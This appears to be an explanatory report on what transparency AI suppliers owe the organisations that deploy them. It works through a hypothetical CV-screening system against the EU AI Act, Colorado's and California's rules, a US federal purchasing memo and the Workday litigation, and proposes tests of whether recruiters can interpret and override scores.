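# Making AI systems understandable to the organisations that deploy them: what "reasonable steps" require

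## Who has to understand what: developers, deployers and the kinds of transparency

Many organisations use AI systems bought from other companies to help make decisions about people, for example when employers sort job applicants or banks assess loans. Laws and contracts increasingly require suppliers to make the operation of these systems understandable to the organisations that use them, but the wording is often vague. The European Union's AI Act requires certain systems to be "sufficiently transparent", and contracts use phrases such as "reasonable steps" or "good industry practice". Engineers cannot tell from these phrases what to build or document.

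The duty exists because the organisation that uses an AI system answers for the decisions made with it, yet did not build the system and often cannot inspect it. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) makes this responsibility explicit for employers. An employer facing a discrimination complaint cannot defend itself by pointing to its use of automated hiring technology, although the court may consider how good and how recent its anti-bias testing was.

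An employer may have trouble getting such tests. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing the company that sells the screening software in a federal court in San Francisco. Derek Mobley, the first of them, alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools and got none. The court held in July 2024 that the applicants had plausibly alleged that Workday acts as the employers' agent, according to Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024). Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) quotes a filing of 10 November 2026 in which Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". The applicants have not yet proved their claims, and the court will not hear their request to sue as a class until March 2027.

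The applicants asked for Workday's bias-testing data and for its customers' applicant data, and in May 2026 the court refused both requests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, explain that the court found the testing data privileged, because Workday's lawyers had curated it to give legal advice, and found that the applicants had not shown that Workday controls its customers' data. Meanwhile, some of the third parties the applicants had subpoenaed for the same data had told them to ask Workday for it. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, concludes that employers cannot count on the vendor's tests and will need evidence of their own.

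### One hiring system and the four parties to it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an employer receives several hundred applications for each vacancy and buys software to screen them. A statistical model that the vendor trained on past hiring records scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A language model that the vendor licenses from another company summarises each application in a paragraph. A recruiter reads the score and the summary and decides whom to invite. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) work with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to study a similar product, in which the licensed model can also score applicants.

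A developer builds an AI model or system and supplies it to others; the AI Act calls the company that puts a system on the market the "provider". An integrator builds a product on another company's model. The software vendor here is both, since it developed the scoring model and integrated the language model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, here the employer, and the affected person is the applicant.

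| Party | In the hiring example | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained the language model | The model's internals, its training data, the developer's own tests | How recruiters use the summaries, and who got the job |
| Integrator | The software vendor | Everything about its own scoring model; the language model's inputs, outputs and documentation | How the language model works inside; the recruiter's reasons for a decision |
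| Deployer | The employer | Scores, summaries, instructions, its own settings and hiring results | The inside of either model; tests that the vendor keeps to itself |
| Affected person | The applicant | The decision, and whatever notice or explanation the employer gives | Nearly everything else |

These labels are not used consistently. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), "deployer" means the firm that adapts a model for a particular use, which is roughly what this report calls the integrator, so a contract should define the word. A company can also change roles without noticing. According to *Responsible AI in Business* (2026), TRAIBER.NRW's guide for small and medium-sized firms, the employer would count as a provider under the AI Act if it built its own summariser on an open model such as Meta's Llama and offered it to its recruiters under its own name.

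Some of the gaps in the table are deliberate. According to Punzi and colleagues, the AI Act entitles the vendor only to a high-level description of the language model, its development and its data, while only the EU's AI Office and national authorities receive the detailed account of training methods and design choices. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reports that developers who sign the EU's voluntary code of practice must send the vendor up-to-date documentation within 14 days of a request, but Punzi and colleagues find that the code adds little to the documentation's required contents. The vendor must still show that the whole product complies. Punzi and colleagues' checklist for doing so has 488 questions. One is whether the vendor can see the whole computation, including third-party components, which is not possible with a closed language model.

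Other gaps would remain even if every company were willing to share information. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents the chain as a directed graph, with a node for each model or dataset and an arrow for each dependence. The owner of a node typically knows its direct suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, but rarely the whole graph, and problems can arise between two suppliers further up. Suppose the vendor tests the summaries on a public collection of CVs that the language model's developer had already used for training. The results will look better than they should, and the vendor may have no way of noticing.

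Hopkins and colleagues show, by formal argument and by experiment, that explanations also lose fidelity as a chain grows longer and wider. One of their example chains is a hiring tool that starts with software for reading scanned text. If that software misreads a diploma, an explanation computed at the end of the chain may correctly attribute the low score to a missing degree but not reveal that the diploma was misread.

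Language models add another blind spot, the system prompt (the standing instructions a company places ahead of the user's text). Several companies in a chain may each add their own. A company can't see the instructions added by those above it unless someone discloses them, so the employer sees neither the developer's nor the vendor's. *Position is Power* (2025) goes slightly too far in saying that each company can see only its own contribution, because a developer that hosts the model also receives the vendor's prompts.

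The employer knows things that nobody upstream knows, especially what it uses the scores for and what happens when they are wrong. So more disclosure from upstream companies would not by itself give any one party the full picture. It would also leave in place the temptation, described in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), for each company to answer only for the component it directly controls.

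### Four things called transparency

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) calls transparency "widely required but poorly defined". The term covers at least four different things, and a supplier can deliver any one of them without the others.

*Documentation* is a written description of a system, covering its purpose, its limits, the data behind it and its measured performance. For instance, the vendor's manual includes a warning that nobody has tested the score on applications for management posts.

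*Traceability* means that someone can later reconstruct what happened. For example, a log entry might show that version 2.3 of the scoring model gave application 4127 a score of 62 on 3 March.

An *explanation of an output* is an account of why the system gave one particular result, for example that application 4127 scored below the cut-off of 70 because the CV mentioned no forklift licence.

*Interpretability* means understanding the computation inside a model, because the model is simple or because someone has analysed its internals. If the vendor built the score as a sum of twelve weighted items, a recruiter could recompute it on paper.

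Published sources use "interpretability" inconsistently, and anyone reading a contract should expect the same inconsistency there. TRAIBER.NRW uses the word for a model that people can understand from its structure. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) uses it for a set of checks that includes whether the supplier has explained its technical terms in understandable language. A vendor who promises an "interpretable" system might therefore have to provide either a model the employer can follow step by step or a glossary of technical terms. Specialists can also confuse interpretability with explainability. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026) carries a note, added after publication, that a definition it had quoted for explainability was originally a definition of interpretability.

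Documentation is the easiest of the four to produce, so a large amount of it is weak evidence that the employer can explain or reconstruct a rejection. *Model Cards Revisited* (2025) examined model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. Basic facts such as a model's purpose were the most common content in its transparency category. None of the cards contained anything on explainability, and information on traceability was also missing. The cards described models and were written before most of the present duties applied, so a vendor's manual for a finished product ought to be better.

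Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation accounts for one output, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves in general. Suppose the twelve-item score gives 3 points for each year of experience and 8 points for a forklift licence. A correct global explanation would be that experience matters most across all applicants, since twenty years of it are worth 60 points. But applicant 4127 has average experience and no licence, and would have scored exactly 70 with one. Telling this applicant that the system mainly rewards experience would be accurate but would not help them understand their score. Conversely, even many correct local explanations will not by themselves show that the model marks older applicants down as a group.

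Some questions about a decision cannot be answered by examining the model. Brännström and colleagues, who worked on a recruitment tool for a municipality, point out that "Why was the candidate rejected?" is a question about a process that includes competitors and acceptance criteria. Perhaps the employer had ten interview slots and forty people scored higher. They therefore treat transparency as a relation between a system and a person, such as a recruiter, an auditor or an applicant. The system is transparent to that person to the degree that it can settle their legitimate questions. They deliberately set aside whether the person would understand the answer. An employer must consider that too, but it is sensible to establish first that the information exists, since plain language cannot make up for missing information.

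### Why full disclosure is not understanding

Secrecy is only part of the problem, so a developer that published everything may still not have discharged the duty. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) encourages the opposite view by sorting language models into transparent ones, whose architecture and parameters are public, and opaque ones, whose developers keep them closed. Punzi and colleagues are more careful and count two sources of opacity: corporate secrecy in closed models, and an inaccessibility of the algorithm that persists even in open-source ones.

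A model's parameters are the numbers that training has adjusted. In the twelve-item score, each is labelled, so anyone who reads "8 points for a forklift licence" knows what that number does. A language model has billions of parameters. To summarise an application, its software turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds these with the parameters through many layers, and produces the summary a fragment of a word at a time. Nobody assigned a meaning to any of the parameters. Training adjusted them all repeatedly, in small steps, to predict text better, and one parameter may play a part in summarising CVs, translating recipes and writing code.

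The philosopher Kathleen Creel, whose distinctions Brännström and colleagues summarise, distinguishes knowing how a program is realised in code from knowing the algorithm it carries out as a whole. Publishing a model makes its code and parameters available, but the algorithm still has to be discovered. A person reading one parameter per second would need about 250 years to get through a model with eight billion parameters, which is small by present standards, and would still know very little about the model. Researchers can trace parts of a large model's algorithm, but nobody can yet give a full account of it.

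Disclosure is still useful. Punzi and colleagues note that with an open model, the vendor can analyse which features influence a score and test for deterioration after a change, which is harder or impossible through a closed model's interface. But this access only helps employers understand a system if someone does the analysis, and most employers have no staff to do it.

According to the AI Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 72*, deployers should be able to "understand how the AI system works". If that meant a full account of the computation, it would rule out every large language model. The rest of the recital covers capabilities, limitations, circumstances that create risk and help with interpreting outputs. All of that is *operational transparency*, meaning information that lets a deployer use, supervise and question a system, including its purpose, limits, measured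 performance, logs and changes. The vendor in the hiring example can supply this information today for both models, at least as far as it can test them from outside.

### "Reasonable steps" as a standard of effort

A duty to take reasonable steps requires appropriate effort rather than a particular result, and it has no fixed technical content. New Zealand's privacy law imposes such a duty, which applies directly to the hiring example. An organisation must take reasonable steps to make sure that personal information is accurate, complete and not misleading before using it, and Strydom argues that a score about an applicant is personal information in this sense. The principle doesn't list the steps, set an error rate or prescribe a method of explanation. Someone has to work these out from what the deployer needs to do with the system, what the supplier can provide and what it would cost, and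 a court may later disagree. The vendor can hardly fall short of such a standard by failing to explain every computation in a language model, since nobody can do that. But it could fall short by failing to record which version of its own model scored an applicant, since that takes only one more field in a log.

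## Identify the duties in European and American law

Unlike New Zealand's privacy principle, several newer laws list at least some of the steps they require, so a supplier should look for a list before arguing about what is reasonable. The list that applies depends mostly on where the deployer operates and what it uses the system for. The hiring vendor could have to follow three lists if it sells the same product in Munich, Denver and Los Angeles.

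### Article 13 of the AI Act, paragraph by paragraph

The AI Act's main transparency duty, in Article 13, falls on providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as high-risk, along with credit scoring and exam scoring, so the hiring vendor has to comply.

The first duty is to design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and to use that output appropriately. A manual alone cannot satisfy this duty. The hiring software itself is at fault if it shows a score of 62 with no scale and no warning that half the CV failed to load.

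The same paragraph comes close to defining "sufficiently" by requiring a type and degree of transparency appropriate for the provider and the deployer to meet their own obligations under Section 3 of the chapter. For deployers, these are mostly in Article 26. An employer must follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it is using such a system to help decide about them. The vendor can therefore test whether its system is sufficiently transparent by asking whether the employer could do each of these things with what the vendor has supplied.

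The second paragraph requires the system to come with instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear", and also relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers. Conciseness and completeness conflict, and because a deployer is an organisation, it is unclear who in it must be able to understand the instructions. The sensible reader to write for is the person the deployer puts in charge of oversight, since that person has to act on them.

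The third paragraph lists the minimum contents. The table follows the text in the European Commission's *Article 13*, and its entries for the hiring software are invented.

| Item in 13(3) | Required content | Qualifier | Possible entry for the hiring software |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Provider's identity and contact details | None | The vendor's name and a staffed address |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | None | Ranking applications for warehouse jobs |
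| (b)(ii) | Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what may affect them | None | Error rates, which are higher for scanned CVs |
| (b)(iii) | Circumstances that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse | None | Recruiters rejecting everyone below the cut-off unread |
| (b)(iv) | The system's capabilities for providing information relevant to explaining its output | "where applicable" | A screen showing which items cost the applicant points |
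| (b)(v) | Performance for particular persons or groups | "when appropriate" | Results by sex and age band |
| (b)(vi) | Specifications for input data, and other relevant information about the datasets | "when appropriate" | German and English CVs only |
| (b)(vii) | Information for interpreting the output and using it appropriately | "where applicable" | A 62 is not a 62 per cent chance of doing the job well |
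| (c) | Changes the provider planned at the first conformity assessment | "if any" | Retraining every January |
| (d) | Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpreting outputs | None | An override button with a field for reasons |
| (e) | Computing resources, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | None | Supported until 2031 |
| (f) | Mechanisms for collecting, storing and interpreting logs | "where relevant" | How to export the log for one applicant |

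Half of the twelve items carry a qualifier, but the qualifiers give a provider less room than it might hope for. A provider must report performance by group "when appropriate", for example, and that probably includes any hiring system. Item (d) has no qualifier, so a provider that skips (iv) and (vii) as inapplicable must still describe its technical aids to interpretation under (d). It must also satisfy the first paragraph.

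### Whether the provider owes an explanation of each output

Item (iv) requires the provider to describe, "where applicable", any ability the system has to supply explanatory information, but it does not by itself require the provider to build that ability.

This supports a narrow reading of Article 13, in which the vendor must give the employer enough information to use a score sensibly: what 62 means, how often such scores are wrong and when to disregard them. The first paragraph of Article 13 uses the verb "interpret". Where the legislators wanted a decision explained, they used that word, in Article 86, and placed the duty on the deployer. Article 86 is also outside Section 3, which contains the obligations used to set the level of transparency under Article 13.

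On a broader reading, the vendor must build the system so that the employer can find out why applicant 4127 got a 62. The best support for this reading is Article 14, on human oversight, which requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available, and to disregard or reverse it. A recruiter who doesn't know what produced a score has little basis for reversing it unless they ignore it and assess the applicant again.

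Article 86 of the Act gives deployers a further practical reason to understand their high-risk systems, because people affected by decisions based on those systems' output can require an explanation. The right covers nearly all the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring. It applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain, clearly and meaningfully, the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. The General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, has its own rule on solely automated decisions, which the EU Court of Justice interpreted in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet*.

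In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) connect the two articles by proposing that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating which conclusions the reader can and cannot draw from it. A provider could supply the cards under Article 13, and the deployer could then use them to write the explanation it owes under Article 86. This division of labour is plausible, but they argue only that the cards could help to meet Article 13, not that a provider without them would breach it.

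Either side can also quote the Commission's web page on the Act, though the page is not law. It concedes that people often cannot find out why an AI system reached a decision. One side can argue that legislators who knew this perhaps did not mean to demand explanations that nobody could give. But the Commission gives the problem as a reason for having the Act, and its example is a job applicant who may have been treated unfairly, which suggests that they did.

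The narrow reading fits the words of Article 13 better, but how far the vendor can rely on it depends on how the employer uses the score. If the recruiter reads every application and treats the score as one consideration among several, the main elements of the decision are the recruiter's own reasons, which the employer can explain without the vendor's help. If the employer instead rejects everyone who scores below 70, the score effectively determines the decision. Telling applicant 4127 only that they scored 62 would hardly be a meaningful explanation, and only the vendor can explain how the system reached that score. A vendor that knows its customers use cut-offs should plan to give reasons for individual scores, whichever reading a court eventually adopts.

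Neither reading requires a full account of the language model's computation, which no provider could give.

### When the European duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Omnibus was signed on 8 July and published on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July.

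Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone systems in Annex III, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices. The annotated text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* gives the same dates. The wording of Article 13 has not changed. The Commission's version, which follows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, marks no amendment to it.

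Article 111(2) exempts systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies who benefits, so a vendor with an older product should read that provision before assuming that its deadline is December 2027. It should not rely on the exemption for long, because hiring software rarely goes years without a redesign and customers will probably want the documents anyway.

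The other complication is the right to an explanation in Article 86. White & Case describe the postponement as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX. Read literally, the right may therefore have applied since August 2026. But it concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems are not yet in force, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of it before December 2027. An employer that receives a request for an explanation now would do better to answer it than to dispute whether the right applies.

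The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a technical standard that covers transparency, logging and human oversight (draft prEN 18229-1). Once the EU publishes the reference of such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Günther and colleagues report that the standards were still in development in October 2026, so anyone who signs a contract today promising compliance with "the harmonised standard" is agreeing to follow a text that may still change.

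Article 96 also directs the Commission to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15 (including Article 13) and Article 25. A vendor should check for these before it finalises its instructions. The Commission's 2026 guidelines on Article 50 also concern transparency, but they cover a different duty, which is to tell people that they are talking to an AI system or that AI generated what they are looking at. A chatbot can comply with Article 50 even if the company using it does not know its error rate.

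### What the vendor can demand from its own suppliers

The vendor must satisfy Article 13 for the whole product, including the language model it licenses. Two provisions help it get the information it needs, one much stronger than the other.

Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component, tool or service for it to make a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act, based on the generally acknowledged state of the art. Companies that publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

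On paper this right is strong, because it extends to technical access and covers whatever the provider needs. But the two companies must settle its contents between themselves, and a small software vendor that licenses a model on the developer's standard terms has little power to negotiate. The article gives no minimum list to fall back on. The article is also part of Chapter III, so it starts to apply only with the other high-risk rules.

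Since 2 August 2025, Article 53(1)(b) has required developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build on their models. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own obligations. Annex XII sets the minimum contents: the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable-use policy, the release date, the architecture and number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs, the licence, the technical means of integration, and information on the training data. Models under a free and open-source licence are exempt unless they pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

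Annex XII does not list test results or information on explaining an output. The hiring vendor could receive every item on it and still not know how often the model leaves a qualification out of a summary. The vendor could fairly argue that "a good understanding of limitations" requires such figures, but the developer may reply that it has never measured the model on CVs. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a standard documentation form that marks whether each entry is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies. The form saves both sides work, but Punzi and colleagues found that the code adds little to the required contents, so the vendor will have to test the summaries itself.

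### Colorado: documents from the developer, reasons for the reviewer

Colorado's duties start much sooner, on 1 January 2027, under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. According to Davis Polk, the legislators dropped the older law's duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments, and concentrated on disclosure. A list of documents defines the developer's task more clearly than "reasonable care", but the act still uses vague terms. The documents must be "reasonably understandable to a deployer", and notice of changes must come "within a reasonable time".

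The act applies to technology that processes personal data to produce an output, when that output materially influences a consequential decision about a person in employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that, unlike California's rules, the act has no threshold for business size, and it covers non-profit organisations.

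A score from 0 to 100 that recruiters rely on clearly meets this definition. The language model's summary may not, because the act exempts tools that a person uses solely to summarise or organise information for human review. But the act treats scores, rankings, recommendations and "other inference" differently from summaries, and the state's draft rules of August 2026 define an inference to include any opinion or characterisation. A summary that lists an applicant's previous jobs would probably be exempt, while one that calls the applicant "a weak fit for shift work" probably would not.

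From January, a developer must make the following available to each deployer:

- a general statement of the intended uses, and of known harmful or inappropriate ones;
- the categories of data used in training, as far as the developer knows them;
- known limitations, including risks and circumstances in which nobody should use the system;
- instructions for appropriate use, monitoring and, where applicable, meaningful human review;
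- the information the deployer reasonably needs for its own notices to affected people.

A developer can protect trade secrets, but it must tell the deployer if it withholds information needed for those notices. It must also report material updates, which can include changes to model parameters or default settings. Public release notes meet this duty only if the developer tells each deployer directly that they exist. Developers and deployers must keep their records for at least three years.

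The language model's developer will often not have these duties. The act covers the maker of a component only if it designed, marketed or contracted the component for use in a covered system, and it excludes a maker that does not actually know that its component was integrated. Byte Back (2026) reports that the August draft rules extend obligations to "midstream developers". The draft by the Colorado Department of Law (2026) defines these as companies that integrate one covered system into another and pass the result on. The hiring vendor has duties whether or not it is a midstream developer, because it sells a covered system of its own.

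Unlike Article 13, the Colorado list does not include a measured error rate. A developer must disclose "known limitations", so one that never tests its product has few to disclose. The Colorado Department of Law appears to have seen the problem. In its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), it asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests, with methods and results, and to say so when they have done none. This may be the most important open point in the rules for employers worried by the *Workday* litigation, in which the applicants tried and failed to get the vendor's testing data.

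The act has no general duty to explain outputs, but its definition of meaningful human review comes close to one. A rejected applicant can ask for such a review, and the employer must offer it as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the available primary evidence, must not default to the system's output, and must have enough information to understand the "principal factors used to generate the output". That information need not include source code, model weights or other trade secrets.

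The employer will usually have to get those factors from the vendor, but the law does not clearly require the vendor to supply them. The developer's duty to supply whatever else the deployer needs refers only to the section on notices, and human review is in the next section. The employer must therefore rely on the developer's duty to provide instructions for meaningful human review, and a vendor could argue that general instructions are enough. The definition also does not settle whether the principal factors are those behind an individual score or those the model uses in general. The first reading makes more sense because a review concerns one person's case. An employer that wants to be sure of getting the factors should require them in the contract.

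Fisher Phillips read the August draft of Colorado's rules to mean that an employer breaches its notice duty if it cannot explain the principal reasons for an adverse result. They conclude that employers in Colorado will be unable to use a tool for employment decisions if its vendor cannot produce the reasons behind an individual output. If the final rules keep this provision, Colorado will require explanations of individual outputs more clearly than the AI Act does, even though the Colorado statute requires less. The vendor would then have its own duty to supply the reasons, because the employer would need them for the notice.

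#### The unfinished rules

The Department revised the draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. The final text had not yet been issued, although the act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) describes what the October draft would require while setting out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections.

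One dispute is about when a score "materially influences" a decision. In August the Department proposed two standards. Under the first, a score would count if it was more than a trivial factor. Under the second, it might not count if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The Department chose the second, but it presumes that the score influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the outcome was consistent with it. The employer can rebut this presumption by showing otherwise.

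Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, since it also applies when a recruiter independently reaches the same conclusion as the tool. That is true, and a good recruiter will often agree with a good tool. But the employer can rebut the presumption by showing that someone with the necessary authority and expertise reviewed substantial other information. It seems fair to ask the employer for this evidence, since no other party is likely to have it. An employer that automatically rejects everyone scoring under 70 will have no such evidence.

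Other provisions in the October draft would send employers back to their vendors for information:

- A deployer would have to name the sources of the personal data used, down to the particular data broker or school. The draft presumes that it knows the sources its vendor drew on.
- A final score or ranking would count as personal data, so applicants could request it.
- Where someone else holds the relevant data, the deployer would have 15 days to give the applicant a list of every such third party.

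Crenshaw calls tracing sources operationally infeasible and warns that people could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. The warning about scores is not very convincing for hiring, where each applicant learns only one score. The objection to tracing is stronger, because an employer cannot name a data broker that its vendor has never mentioned. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, instead asked the Department for stronger rules.

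The start date is not completely certain either. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the Colorado legislation in court, and Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case could delay the new act (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that xAI filed the suit in April against the predecessor law, and describes enforcement as suspended. The Department nevertheless kept 1 January in its October draft, and on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan was still treating it as the deadline, so suppliers should too.

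Enforcement will probably be light at first. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and the Department has announced that it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. Until 2030, the attorney general must also send notice of a curable violation and allow 60 days to cure it, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. Crenshaw objects, with some justification, that the Department's announcement does not bind anyone later.

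The act gives developers their own reason to document their systems carefully. In a discrimination suit, courts must divide fault between developer and deployer, and the developer is not liable under the act for a use it did not intend, document, market, configure or contract for. A vendor that describes its product as suitable for "all recruitment needs" could therefore be liable for many more uses than one that names only warehouse jobs.

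### California and federal purchasing

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, made under the state's consumer privacy law, also take effect on 1 January 2027. They cover fewer systems. According to Zweifel-Keegan, they apply only to businesses that meet one of the privacy law's thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million or processing the data of 100,000 consumers or households a year. The technology must also substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement.

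The test for human involvement gives employers a legal reason to want transparency. A reviewer counts only if they know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. An employer whose recruiters meet all these conditions falls outside the rules, but the rules apply if the recruiters cannot interpret the score, however many of them review it. A vendor that explains its score well may therefore spare its customers these obligations.

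For employers covered by the rules, those obligations are more detailed than Colorado's. Before collecting the data, the business must describe how the technology works, which categories of personal information affect the output and what role a human plays. Afterwards, a person can ask how the system processed their information to generate the output, including the parameters and the output itself, which is close to an explanation of an individual result. The business must also offer a way to opt out or an appeal to a human reviewer, with an exception for tools that solely assess ability to do a job and do so without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on that exception will want evidence from the vendor that the tool works. The duties Zweifel-Keegan describes fall on the business using the technology, so a vendor will mostly encounter them as questions from its customers.

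The US government uses its purchasing rules to require transparency from its suppliers. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued Memorandum M-26-04, which applies to large language models that federal agencies buy. The memorandum implements an executive order against ideological bias in AI, so its aim is narrower than that of the laws above, but it requires much the same documents.

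The memorandum has two tiers. At a minimum, agencies must obtain an acceptable-use policy, a model, system or data card, resources that help users, and a way for users to report problematic outputs. For agencies that need more, the enhanced tier covers the developer's training choices, its evaluations, the controls available to the customer, and any third-party changes to the model, which matter when the agency buys from an integrator. The memorandum also advises agencies against demanding model weights. A private employer will struggle to argue that reasonable transparency must include weights if one of the world's largest software customers can do without them.

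The table sets out who owes what under each of these instruments.

| Instrument | Who owes it to whom | What they owe | From when | Explanation of single outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider to deployer | Transparent design and instructions for use | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Not expressly; information for interpreting outputs "where applicable" |
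| AI Act, Article 25(4) | Component supplier to provider | Information, technical access and assistance, by written agreement | Same dates | Only if the provider needs it to comply |
| AI Act, Article 53(1)(b) | General-purpose model developer to companies building on the model | Documentation with at least the Annex XII contents | 2 August 2025 | No |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer to affected person | Notice that it uses a high-risk system | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) | No |
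| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Uncertain; in practice probably 2 December 2027 | Of the decision; of the output where the output decided it |
| Colorado SB 26-189, developers | Developer to deployer | Uses, training data categories, known limitations, instructions, updates | 1 January 2027 | Indirectly, through the "principal factors" a human reviewer needs |
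| Colorado SB 26-189, deployers | Deployer to affected person | Advance notice; within 30 days of an adverse outcome, the system's role and the person's rights | 1 January 2027 | Not in the act; the August draft rules would add principal reasons |
| California rules | Business using the technology to affected person | Advance notice, access to information, opt-out or appeal | 1 January 2027 | Yes, on request |
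| Memorandum M-26-04 | Language model vendor to federal agency | Use policy, model, system or data card, user resources, feedback channel; more in the enhanced tier | Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies | No |

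## Decide what the deployer must be able to do, and test it

Laws can list the documents a supplier must hand over, but handing them over does not show that anyone understood them. Colorado requires the hiring vendor's manual to be "reasonably understandable to a deployer". To test this, lawyers could give a recruiter the manual and a score of 62 and ask what the recruiter would do next. They would learn more, and sooner, than by debating the manual themselves.

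*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) gives a general argument for this kind of testing. Nobody can measure a model's interpretability directly, but a designer can change the number of inputs or the screen layout and measure whether people predict, follow or correct the model better. The paper concludes that interpretability should be "defined by user behavior, not by what appeals to the modeler's intuition". For the hiring software, that means starting from what its users have to do.

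### Five tasks

Article 14 of the AI Act lists most of the tasks a deployer must be able to perform. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces the full text. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, watch for malfunctions, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret and override its outputs, and stop it. Article 86 and the American rules add the task of giving reasons to the affected person. Someone must also be able to use the logs when things go wrong.

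| Task | Who does it at the employer | What information it takes | A question that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the system suits the use | Head of recruitment, before buying and before each new use | Intended purpose; the jobs, languages and groups the vendor tested; error rates; known harmful uses | "You need a night-shift supervisor. May you use the score?" |
| Read an output correctly | Every recruiter | The scale; what the score predicts; how often it is wrong; warnings about incomplete input | "One applicant has 62 and another 66. What does that tell you?" |
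| Notice and override a wrong output | Every recruiter, with a senior colleague for borderline cases | The original application beside the score; typical errors; signs that this output is doubtful; a working override | "Here are 50 scored applications. Which scores would you disregard?" |
| Give reasons to an affected person | The HR officer who answers applicants | What lowered this score; what part the score played; the recruiter's own reasons | "Write to applicant 4127 and explain the rejection." |
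| Investigate an incident | Compliance officer, with the IT department | Versions, inputs, settings and overrides in the log; a history of changes; a contact at the vendor; a way to stop the system | "Forty people got the same score on 3 March. Find out why." |

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, likewise divides the work among several roles. An operator may monitor single outputs while a domain expert reviews borderline cases, developers analyse the system's behaviour over time, and a compliance officer watches how operators and developers communicate. So "the deployer understands the system" is several claims about different people, since the compliance officer needs to understand the log format and the recruiter doesn't.

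The questions should also test for wrong conclusions that people tend to draw. Günther and colleagues, who proposed the explanation cards described above, give the example of a loan applicant whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She plans to save the money over two years and assumes the advice will still hold when she is two years older, but with a complex model it may not. A similar question for the HR officer could be: "Applicant 4127 gets a forklift licence and reapplies next spring. Will the score reach 70?" A good answer would mention that the vendor retrains the model every January.

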